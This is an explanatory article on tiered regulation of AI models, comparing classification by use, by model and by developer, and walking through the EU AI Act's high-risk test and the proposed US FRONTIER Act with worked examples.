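# Tiered regulation of large AI models by domain and severity of harm

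## What it means to regulate AI models in tiers

Tiered regulation of artificial intelligence sorts AI models, or their uses, into classes called tiers according to the harm they could do, and attaches heavier duties to the higher tiers. The lowest tier may carry no duties. In the highest, a company may have to pay for outside testing, check who its users are, or keep the product off the market. The best-known law of this kind is the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Parliament's short briefing *AI Act* (2025), the law grades AI systems by the risks they pose and the most versatile models by their capabilities.

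Regulators used this approach before applying it to AI. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, where policy makers saw a crisis of over-regulation and wanted to focus limited regulatory effort where it was most needed. Food safety, banking, medicine and environmental protection all have versions of it now, but they differ so much that Fry doubts "risk-based" names a single method. They share only a basic procedure, in which the regulator defines and measures risk, then uses the result to decide which firms or products to ban, watch closely or leave alone.

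### Models, systems and who answers for them

A model is the trained AI, in practice a large file of numbers that turns inputs into outputs. A system is a product or service that contains one or more models and that somebody uses. A chat website is a system because it combines a model with an interface, standing instructions and usually one or two filters. According to the European Commission, an AI agent, a program that takes steps towards a goal on its own, typically counts as a system too, because it usually has an interface. A model cannot misjudge a patient's condition or hit a pedestrian until it is used in a system, but its capabilities carry over to every system that contains it.

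Some AI models do one job, such as reading chest X-rays. Others, which the AI Act calls general-purpose AI models, can do many tasks, and companies can build them into many systems.

The law also has to define who owes the duties. Under the AI Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider is whoever develops a model or system, or pays someone else to develop it, and puts it on the market under their own name or brand. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system in their own work or business, which excludes a person using a chatbot at home for private purposes. A company that builds a model into its own system is a "downstream provider", whether it made the model or licensed it from another firm.

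### One model, four uses

Suppose a developer trains one general-purpose model and sells access to it. Four customers put it to work:

- (a) An insurance office drafts letters with it.
- (b) A hospital uses it for advice on triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care.
- (c) A warehouse uses it to direct a robot that carries pallets among the staff.
- (d) A laboratory uses it to help design proteins, for example an enzyme that survives higher temperatures.

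All four organisations use the same model, but different people are answerable for it in each case. If the insurance office subscribes to the developer's writing tool, the developer is the provider of both the model and the system, and the office is the deployer. The hospital more likely buys its triage tool from a medical software firm, which is then the provider of that system. Likewise, the robot's manufacturer is the provider of the system the warehouse uses. If the laboratory writes its own software around the model and runs it in-house under its own name, it is both the provider and the deployer of that system under the definitions above.

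How much a regulator should worry about each use depends on the severity and likelihood of harm. Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, measured in deaths, injuries, losses or violated rights. Likelihood is how probable that harm is over a stated period or number of uses. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the two.

The "stated period or number of uses" matters in that definition because an error that is rare per use can still happen several times a year. In an invented example, a letter tool gets a date wrong once in two hundred letters, and somebody has to make a phone call. A triage tool ranks a patient with a heart attack too low once in fifty thousand visits, which a hospital group with half a million visits a year would see ten times a year.

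A threshold is the measured value at which a model or system moves into a higher tier. For instance, a regulator could put a warehouse robot in a higher tier once it travels faster than a certain speed near people.

A law without tiers would impose the same duties on every use of AI. If it were written for protein design, it might require identity checks on every user, expert testing for help with biological weapons, and records of every request. The insurance office would then have to verify its clerks before they could write to a customer about a late payment, which would make nobody safer. A law written for letters might require only a notice that an AI wrote the text, which would do nothing to stop someone from using the protein tool to try to make a toxin more potent. A compromise would still burden the office and would probably still be too weak for the laboratory.

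The uses also differ in how harm comes about. In the hospital and the warehouse, people get hurt mainly when the model makes a mistake. In protein design, the worst case is a model that works perfectly for someone with bad intentions, so improving the model can increase the danger. Safeguards suited to one use, such as identity checks for protein design or an emergency stop button for a warehouse robot, do not help with the other, so a scheme has to vary its duties by domain as well as by severity. The European Union moved in this direction in 2026, when it amended the AI Act so that AI in machinery falls mostly under the separate machinery regulation.

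A single use may need more than one tier. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology questions AI models refuse, sorts its questions into three sets. A model following this scheme would answer the broadest set for anyone, answer the middle set only for verified researchers, and generally refuse the most dangerous set. Under such a scheme, the laboratory in use (d) could ask most of its questions freely and would face a check only for some. Tiers can also apply to the data that goes into a model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes five levels for data about disease-causing organisms.

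### An older scheme: biosafety levels

Laboratories that handle germs have used four safety tiers for decades, and AI schemes borrow from them openly. *Biosafety Level Requirements*, from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes the levels, each of which keeps the controls of the one below. At level 1, for agents not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults, staff can work at an open bench with lab coats, gloves and a sink nearby. Level 2 restricts entry during work and moves anything that might splash or create an infectious mist into a safety cabinet. Level 3 covers germs that may spread through the air and kill. All work happens in cabinets, air flows inward from the corridor, staff enter through two interlocked doors, and an occupational health programme monitors them for infection. Level 4 is for life-threatening airborne agents with no vaccine or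 treatment, and it adds a separate building or isolated zone, sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, and a shower on the way out.

A biosafety level is assigned to a project or activity rather than to a germ. Germs are classified separately, into risk groups 1 to 4, and *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the risk group does not automatically determine the biosafety level. For example, tuberculosis bacteria in a sealed culture expose hardly anyone, but breaking up a concentrated pellet of them with sound waves carries a greater risk of exposure. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* (Cena-Diez, 2026) gives that example and traces the change in approach through the World Health Organization's laboratory manual. The 2004 edition still tied containment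 largely to the germ's risk group, while the 2020 edition removed the automatic link and centred the assessment on the activity. The assessment covers both likelihood and severity, which ASPR's *Biosafety Levels* describes as how likely an exposure is to cause infection and what the consequences would probably be.

AI levels have changed in a similar way, but faster. In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic introduced "AI Safety Levels" for its own models, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels. At first a level could mean a class of models or the safeguards around them. In October 2024 the company restricted the term to the safeguards, so that it could match them to specific capabilities instead of broad categories of model, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Laws have since built on company policies of this type, including California's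 SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

The comparison with biosafety levels has limits. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the main US biosafety manual, is advisory and not meant as regulation, according to its foreword. Also, a level 3 germ is kept behind two doors, whereas a developer can sell the same model to an insurance office and a protein laboratory at the same time.

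### The regulator's tasks

Setting up a tiered scheme requires a series of decisions, each of which constrains the next. Fry reports five from the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin: define who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, categorise it, and link the categories to institutions and resources. For AI, it helps to divide the work slightly differently.

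1. Choose what to classify. If the regulator classifies the model, all four customers land in the same tier. If it classifies each use, the insurance office gets off lightly, but possibly nobody examines the model that all four share.
2. Choose the sorting criterion, the property that makes one item rank above another. It might be the purpose of a system, the computing power that went into a model, or what the model can do in tests. European meat inspectors have an enviably concrete criterion, which is whether bacteria such as *Salmonella* are present.
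3. Set the thresholds. Black and Baldwin's question about tolerable risk returns here, often in disguise. A test can show that a triage tool ranks one urgent patient in ten thousand too low. Whether that is acceptable is a political judgement.
4. Attach duties to each tier, and give each duty to someone able to carry it out. The hospital can insist that a nurse makes the final decision. It cannot test the underlying model for help with weapons; the developer can.
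5. Check the classifications and revise them.

The fifth task is easy to neglect because a scheme looks finished once the duties are written down, but the way people use a system changes. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is whatever the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a clinic buys the letter-drafting tool and a receptionist starts asking it which patient emails look urgent, the tool is now being used for triage, even though its code is the same.

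Assigning the right tier also doesn't guarantee that staff will follow its rules. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a count of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, of which 69.3% involved procedural errors by staff. They also report that 32 of the 34 African countries with at least one level 3 laboratory lack biosafety rules or mandatory training, so a laboratory there can be labelled level 3 with very few safeguards in place.

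### Why grade at all, and what can go wrong

The main reason to regulate in tiers is that regulators have few inspectors and even fewer people who can test an AI model, so time spent on an insurance office leaves less for a protein laboratory. Tiers also leave low-risk users alone, which is a benefit in itself if most uses of AI are more like writing letters than designing toxins.

Tiered regulation depends on putting each item in the right class. An item that lands too high wastes money, and one that lands too low leaves people exposed. Cena-Diez argues that biosafety has had both problems, because rigid links between germ and level produce over-containment in some laboratories and under-protection in others. The proposed remedy, an eight-step procedure, agreed with existing guidance in six worked cases, but tests have yet to show whether assessors at different institutions would reach the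 same level with it. Given that uncertainty in biosafety, it would be surprising if AI assessors already agreed with one another.

The available evidence suggests that developers have trouble telling whether even their own models have reached a given capability level. Anthropic (2026) found its pre-set capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected after two and a half years of using its policy. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It then supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and those results were also ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they finish. Anthropic had these difficulties despite full access to its models, and an outside regulator would usually know less.

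Fry makes the deeper objection that nobody can calculate the probability or size of the harm from some AI technologies, so calling it a "risk" implies more precision than exists. How much this matters depends on the use. A manufacturer can run a warehouse robot for thousands of hours and count the near misses, but there is no comparable record of people misusing protein design tools to cause mass deaths.

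Some harms may not fit into any tier. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, accepts that risk-based rules work well for dangers such as those to public health or national security, but argues that their focus on measurable risk misses the slow loss of trust in shared sources of information. No single letter from the insurance office causes that loss, but it might happen if a few companies' models write a large share of what people read. Moving the letter tool up a tier would not obviously fix this.

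A regulator that chose the higher tier in every uncertain case would impose heavy duties on nearly everyone, which is the uniform law that tiers were supposed to avoid. Choosing the higher tier is the natural response to doubt, and it is workable for one company with a few models. Anthropic, for example, applied its stricter safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had crossed the threshold for them.

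The company has since loosened the scheme. In its 2026 policy, it calls fixed lists of controls for future capability levels "overly rigid" and instead asks developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe. It acknowledges that people may have very different ideas of what a good argument is, and concludes that third parties should probably decide which developers have to make one and whether they have succeeded.

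## Choosing what to classify: the model, its use or its developer

In the example of one model with four customers, the regulator could assign a tier to each use, to the model they share, or to the company that trained it. This decision comes first because it largely determines who owes the duties and which harms the regulator will notice.

### Classifying by use

A use-based scheme assigns each system a tier according to what it is used for. An insurance office's letter-writing tool goes in a low tier and a hospital's triage tool in a high one. The EU AI Act classifies most systems this way.

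Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that rules should normally target uses and their consequences. In their account, older AI systems built for one task, such as scoring loan applicants or screening tenants, go wrong in similar ways (mostly through unfair or unexplained decisions), so one set of rules can cover them all. The risks of a general-purpose model vary with its use. People use the same model to write children's stories, where the worry is unsuitable content, and to draft legal documents, where it may invent facts or expose a client's secrets. A rule that covers the model in every use has to leave out the details that make each use risky and rely instead on technical properties, such as the model's size or its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). These are easy to measure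 but often a poor guide to harm, so the rules end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

Technical criteria are also easy to dodge. Wang and colleagues give the example of European law on genetically modified crops, which targets plants altered by recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers instead used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, and got crops with similar commercial traits that may be at least as risky. An AI developer could slip under a compute threshold by finding a way to train with less compute. A rule on using AI for triage is harder to dodge, because a hospital can avoid it only by not using AI for triage.

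Regulators also have reason to classify models by use because a model is easier to test on a specific task. If a firm trains a model only to rank emergency patients, it can check the model against past patients whose outcomes are on record, and another firm can repeat the check. A general-purpose model has no single task to check, so testers use sets of sample questions, called benchmarks, but the scores may not predict how well the model does real work.

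*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's good benchmark score under one set of conditions guarantees nothing about its behavior under another. The paper contrasts benchmarks with crash tests. If a car survives a crash at 100 km/h, engineers can expect it to survive one at 60, because they understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI models behave.

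To show how formatting can change a model's safety score, researchers took 160 dangerous requests from an existing benchmark, which counts a model as safe if it refuses. They wrapped each request in 20 versions of the instructions, changing details such as capital letters but not the meaning, and tested 11 language models. Another AI model judged the 35,200 answers. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5% depending on the format, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, by as much as 20%. Some models refused a request in one format and complied in another. These were fairly small models, and a spread of 5% doesn't make a score worthless. But it could easily decide whether a model passes or fails, which is a serious problem if a law relies on the pass mark.

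Stanovsky and colleagues therefore propose two tiers based on the field of application, with no benchmark scores involved:

- The high-risk tier might include medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles and legal decisions. A human expert must oversee the system, and auditors check what it actually produces in use. The authors also want research into keeping that expert engaged, so that the oversight doesn't become a rubber stamp.
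- The lower-risk tier might include tools that summarise text, generate images or recommend content. These need clear warnings and disclaimers for users.

Regulators could run this scheme without following the details of each new model. The scheme would put the hospital in the high tier, the insurance office in the low tier, and the warehouse robot most likely in the high tier with the vehicles.

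The laboratory is harder to classify because its declared purpose is harmless, and nobody declares an intention to design a toxin. Human oversight doesn't help if the overseer is the one who wants the toxin. The experiment in *Beyond Benchmarks* raises the same difficulty. Its test requests concern things like bomb-making and smuggling, and people would put them to a general chatbot, which has no single field of application. If the regulator classified the chatbot with the summarising tools, the main safeguard would be a disclaimer.

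Use-based rules can also apply very broadly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI made a decision with a material effect on a consumer's access to jobs, banking, insurance or similar services. It defined "decision" broadly enough to include small choices leading up to a larger one. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advert. The insurance office's letters might also have counted, if the wording affected the terms a customer got.

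Wang and colleagues accept that some risks call for rules about the technology itself. They set three conditions:

1. Rules about uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
3. The benefits of the technical rule outweigh its harms.

Misuse of AI to create biological weapons is one of their main candidates, since waiting for harm before acting could be disastrous. Even there, they want regulators to look beyond the AI. Someone with a dangerous design still needs biological materials, equipment and skill to turn it into a living organism, and governments can control some of those. A supplier could screen a laboratory's orders regardless of which AI model the laboratory used. This protection weakens if AI finds a way to make a weapon with materials that nobody controls.

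### Classifying by model

Classifying the model lets one check cover every system built on it. The developer tests once whether the model helps with weapons, and none of the four customers has to repeat the test. The developer can also run the check before release, when a problem hasn't yet spread to other systems.

However, such a check is a poor guide to harm that depends on context. How often a triage tool ranks a heart attack too low depends on the hospital's patients, the instructions the software firm wrote, and whether a nurse reviews the ranking. The risk from the warehouse robot depends on its weight, speed and brakes, none of which is a property of the model. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. They argue that a developer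 cannot judge that properly without knowing how people will use the model.

Defining a single model is also difficult. Developers adjust existing models, combine them and surround them with other software, and requiring a new assessment after every minor change would be absurd. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that models can be dangerous in combination. A developer might have a very capable model that can work on its own but has no sensitive biological data, and a much weaker one that does. Each might pass a test alone, but the two together could pose a serious risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention systems in which dozens or hundreds of small models work in parallel, which a threshold set for one large model would miss.

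The regulator could instead move a model up a tier when it shows a dangerous capability. That tracks the danger more closely, but if developers face heavy duties only when they find such a capability, they have a reason to run fewer tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful because regulators rely on developers for much of what they know about these models.

### Classifying by developer

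Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, published by the think tank Carnegie Endowment, would regulate the companies that build "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. They estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies.

Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The spending counts if it goes towards models trained on large, varied datasets and meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning at least comparable to a typical person's. A legislature could choose another figure, count only spending on computing, or combine several tests.

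Once a company crosses the threshold, the duties apply to its activities as a whole. The regulator could ask how it trains and tests models, uses them internally, protects its research secrets, and guards against sabotage by its own staff. The proposal leaves open how strict the duties should be. The lightest version would require companies to disclose their riskiest activities and any dangerous capabilities they find. A stricter version might require them to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or to bring in outside auditors before risky decisions. The strictest version would resemble nuclear regulation, with licences and continuous inspection.

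Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a test based on a developer's spending to model thresholds, partly because companies change more slowly than models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computation on each question, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold. A spending test would still have covered OpenAI if the company was spending enough, whichever technique it used.

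Some risks don't come from any one model. If a foreign government steals a training method, it can build powerful models of its own, and no test of the developer's existing models would reveal the security weakness that allowed the theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI with banking, where a failure inside the firm can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drug manufacturers, by contrast, seldom do anything that makes a medicine riskier after it ships, so it makes sense to regulate medicines one product at a time.

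The approach also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. The company could report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or running, and report major decisions in between, so calling a change an update rather than a release would make no legal difference.

A company could split its spending among several subsidiaries to avoid being classified, but this is probably manageable. Courts and banking regulators already have ways of treating connected firms as one, and evasion would be easy to spot with so few companies involved.

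The more serious problem is that size tests can miss a small developer with a dangerous model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at the governor's request, warns against ordinary measures of company size such as headcount. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation can build an influential and potentially risky model. Size tests can also cover huge companies from other industries that are only trying AI out. Counting only AI spending avoids this, but it can still miss the small developer.

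A developer of specialised biological models could escape the Carnegie trigger because it might spend only a few million dollars, and because a model that only designs proteins isn't meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of firms built the biologically risky ones, a separate company-based scheme might cover them. If the capability spread further, governments might consider restricting who may possess or use such models. That would seriously infringe personal liberty, and its effect would be doubtful unless other countries did the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Even if the capability spread, they think the largest developers would need rules of their own, and they don't want company-based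 regulation to replace every other kind.

### The four uses compared

The table assumes that a large company developed the shared model. It shows what each option would do if a regulator relied on that option alone.

| Use | Classify by use | Classify by model | Classify by developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Insurance letters | Low tier, few duties | Same tier as the other three uses; the developer does most of the work | No duties for the office |
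| (b) Hospital triage | Catches it | Misses errors that depend on patients, instructions and staff | Misses the medical software firm, which spends too little |
| (c) Warehouse robot | Catches it | Misses speed, weight and brakes | Misses the robot's manufacturer |
| (d) Protein design | Misses misuse behind a harmless declared purpose | Catches it if the tests cover biology | Catches it for this developer; misses a small specialist |

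Classification by use works for the hospital and the warehouse, where the declared purpose reveals most of the danger. It fails for the laboratory, where classifying by model or developer works better. A regulator worried about all four uses therefore needs at least two schemes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* reaches a similar conclusion by considering what regulators want to achieve. To spare start-ups, they can exempt small firms. To prevent misuse, they can test models for the relevant capability, and to limit large-scale disruption, they can count users. According to the report, no single measure can probably do all of this.

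Timing also matters because user numbers come too late for a law that needs to influence how a company trains a model. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it can test capabilities only once a model exists, and it can learn how many people rely on the model only after release.

### Why laws combine the options

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, uses the model and the developer together. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a company comes under the bill when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its tier then depends on the company's finances over the previous 36 months, with affiliates counted together:

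| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed outside body to keep assessing whether the company controls catastrophic risk well enough |

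Each tier includes the duties of the tier below it. The spending test for the large tier is looser than Ball and Ramakrishnan's because it gives a company three years to reach $1 billion instead of one. Representative Scott Franklin defends the link to spending in the announcement from Rep. Obernolte's office as a way to reach a handful of companies and leave smaller innovators alone. The bill is still a proposal. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* in mid-September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor.

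The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, such as transparency and auditing requirements, but would leave in place their rules on the use of AI. The two kinds of rules address different harms. The bill covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, so it would not cover a triage tool that fails patients one at a time, no matter how many it fails in a year.

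Existing state laws make much the same distinction. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, California's SB 53 defines frontier models by training compute and reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Separate laws in California, Colorado and Illinois address harms such as discrimination and apply to how people use a system. Maldonado wants to keep the two kinds of law separate so that "frontier" doesn't become a label for every AI problem. For Britain, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) likewise recommends rules for the most powerful systems in addition to rules for particular uses.

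The balance between safety and innovation also varies by market. The Institute for Law & AI contrasts healthcare, where a heavy rule could drive away the many start-ups trying out AI, with frontier development, where a few large companies have steady investment. A burden that a frontier developer would hardly notice could put a small maker of triage software out of business.

A drawback of combining schemes is that somebody has to decide whose duty failed when something goes wrong. If a medical software firm retrains a general-purpose model on its own records and the resulting triage tool misses heart attacks, the fault could lie in the original model, the retraining or both. Wang and colleagues point out that product law is usually meant to separate a faulty component from the product around it, but retraining changes the component itself, so they expect courts to need longer and more expensive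 inquiries.

Even the combined schemes can miss a small developer of a specialized model. A start-up might spend a few million dollars training a model solely on viral genomes and sell it for vaccine design. It would fall far below the compute threshold in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The model would probably also fall outside the bill's definition of a foundation model, which requires broad training data and general output. The responsible official could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, and so could not bring the start-up in later. State laws against discrimination by automated systems would not apply, since the model makes no decisions about people. To reach this developer, a regulator would have to classify the model by its biological capabilities or its training data.

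## Classifying systems by use: the EU AI Act and similar laws

A provider can find a system's tier under the EU AI Act by answering five questions in order:

1. Does the system do something that the Act bans? If so, it is illegal.
2. Is it a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or such a product itself? And does the product need a conformity assessment (a check before sale that it meets legal requirements) by an outside body? If both answers are yes, the system is high-risk, which is the most heavily regulated class of permitted systems.
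3. Does its purpose match a use listed in Annex III of the Act? If so, it is high-risk unless the next answer is yes.
4. Does one of four exceptions apply?
5. Does it talk to people or generate content? If so, transparency duties apply, sometimes on top of the high-risk ones.

If the answer to all five questions is no, hardly any duties apply to the system. Its provider and the organisations that use it still have to help their staff understand AI, although the EU softened that duty in 2026.

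The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed parts of the test in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the additions and deletions.

The Act also required guidance on the high-risk class by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission didn't publish its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) until 19 May. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidelines as a draft after the July amendment, and their chapter on safety components quotes the definition from before it. The guidelines aren't binding, since only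 the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but Secure Privacy expects national inspectors to start from them.

The first question applies only to systems within the Act's scope. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A second exclusion, which matters a good deal for the protein laboratory, covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output.

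### Banned practices

Article 5 bans, among other things, manipulating people into decisions that cause significant harm, building face databases by scraping the internet indiscriminately, and predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime. It also bars police from using live facial recognition in public places except for narrow purposes such as finding a missing person.

Several bans depend on the setting. An employer may not use AI to infer the emotions of staff from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition is generally legal but classed as high-risk.

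The 2026 amendment added bans on systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider violates these bans by selling a system for either purpose. It also violates them if the system's design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible, users can get it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent it.

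Suppose a company sells an image generator for making greeting cards. If customers can repeatedly use it to make nude pictures of a named colleague, the company may not sell it, however it is advertised, unless it has filters that reliably block such requests. The ban on use applies only to people who set out to make the prohibited material. According to the recitals of the European Union regulation, a firm that makes ordinary pictures with a generator that lacks reliable filters breaks no rule.

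Most of the Act relies more heavily on the purpose the provider states, but the new bans depend on what users can produce with a system and on the safeguards around it. Legislators could in principle use the same criteria to ban a protein design tool that readily helps people make toxins, but the current list includes no such ban.

### Safety components

The second question concerns products that already have their own safety laws. Annex I of the Act lists these laws, which cover machinery, toys, lifts, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft, among other things. An AI system can be such a product itself, as some medical software is, or a safety component of one.

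A component can qualify as a safety component in two ways:

- It has a safety function. Since July 2026 this means that the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property.
- Its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose.

The old definition used the phrase "safety function" without explaining it. According to the European Union regulation, this left providers unsure and risked putting more systems in the high-risk class than the danger justified. The amendment therefore excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Another paragraph brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

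An example from the European Commission shows how the two paragraphs interact. An AI that adjusts the burner of a household gas appliance, such as a boiler, to save fuel is in the high tier if a fault could make the boiler give off carbon monoxide or explode, provided the boiler needs an outside assessment. The failure rule applies even though the AI's purpose is efficiency, not safety, which would otherwise seem to place it under the exclusion. An AI that only schedules the heating around the family's habits is not in the high tier, because the worst a fault can do is leave the house cold or raise the bill.

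The boiler's design therefore matters more than the provider's description of the software. A manufacturer might fit a separate mechanical cut-off that stops the gas before the burner becomes dangerous, no matter what the AI does. A fault in the AI would then arguably endanger nobody, and the same software would leave the high tier. This seems a good incentive, because the manufacturer can avoid the heavier duties only by making the boiler safer.

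The amendment probably changes less than its wording suggests. The Commission's May draft, which used the old definition, already left out comfort and efficiency features and applied the failure rule. The amendment may make a difference for property, because the definition still covers failures that endanger property, but the paragraph that brings excluded systems back in mentions only "health and safety". It is unclear whether an efficiency tool in a pump counts if it could flood an empty building without hurting anyone, and a court may have to decide.

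The outside assessment is a separate condition. Some product laws let a manufacturer check its own product if it follows harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that create a legal presumption of compliance. Under the European Commission draft, an AI component stays in the high tier even if the manufacturer chooses that route. The amendment makes clear that a high-risk label doesn't force the manufacturer to hire an outside body where the product law offers the choice. It also excludes from the high tier products that need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

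### The eight areas of Annex III

Annex III deals with systems that can do serious harm without being part of a regulated product. It names eight areas and, within each, the particular uses that are high-risk:

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity and digital networks |
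| Education | Deciding admissions; marking work; detecting cheating |
| Employment | Recruiting staff; managing workers |
| Essential services | Deciding on public benefits; scoring people's credit; pricing life and health insurance; sorting emergency calls and emergency patients |
| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence; assessing the risk that a person will reoffend |
| Migration and borders | Examining asylum and visa applications; assessing the risk posed by travellers |
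| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges; influencing elections |

A system isn't high-risk just because it is used in one of these areas. An AI that books hospital appointments is close to emergency medicine, but it matches no listed use. The European Commission describes the list as exhaustive, but it can add a use if the risk is at least as great as that of the existing uses. It considers factors such as how far people depend on the result, whether they can opt out, and how easily a mistake can be reversed. Adding a ninth area would take a new law.

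Adding human oversight doesn't change the classification either. In the Commission's reading, the Act requires oversight for high-risk systems, so adding it cannot make a system low-risk. A tool that only advises a person can therefore still be high-risk.

Two of the draft's examples concern emergency telephone lines. In the first, an AI transcribes a call as it happens, compares it with earlier calls, and checks for signs of a life-threatening emergency to help the call-taker judge how serious it is. The Commission classes this system as high-risk. In the second, an AI transcribes unclear or panicked calls and picks out relevant keywords. The Commission places this system outside the listed use because it doesn't evaluate the call. Though the reasoning is clear, the two products might run the same speech recognition and highlight the same words. Competent lawyers could easily disagree about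 whether software that shows "chest pain" in bold has evaluated the call.

### The Article 6(3) exceptions

Some systems match a listed use but have little influence on what happens to anyone. Article 6(3) removes a system from the high tier if it meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts school applications by the year group applied for would qualify. Software that scores the applicants would not.
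- It improves work that a person has already finished, for instance by polishing the wording of a report. It must not change the outcome for the people affected.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. An AI might flag that a teacher's latest marks are unusually harsh, but somebody has to review the case properly before any mark changes.
- It does preparatory work, such as finding the legal provisions that bear on a benefits claim. If it goes on to recommend a decision on the claim, it loses the exception.

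The provider makes this assessment itself. It must write down its reasons before putting the system on the market, register the system in an EU database, and show the reasons to the authorities on request. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. The European Commission wants the conditions for the exception read narrowly, and it rejects arguments that a system qualifies because it is harmless for some other reason.

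The exceptions never apply to systems that are high-risk under the product rules, so the boiler manufacturer can't use them. According to the Commission's draft, they also don't apply to one module of a larger arrangement if the arrangement's combined output materially influences a decision about someone. Without that rule, a provider could split a recruitment tool into a sorter, a summariser and a ranker, and claim an exception for the first two.

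Under the third and broadest bar, a listed system that performs profiling is always high-risk. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. For example, software that checks a company's hiring decisions for inconsistencies can't use the third exception if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that is profiling. Many uses in Annex III consist of judging people from their data, so this bar probably excludes a large share of the systems whose providers would like an exception.

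### General-purpose systems and stated purposes

A test based on intended purpose is hard to apply to a chatbot that can do almost anything. The European Commission draft bases the intended purpose on everything the provider publishes. If the instructions, contracts and advertising present a system as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service won't keep a system out of the high-risk category if the provider's website shows a manager using it to rank CVs.

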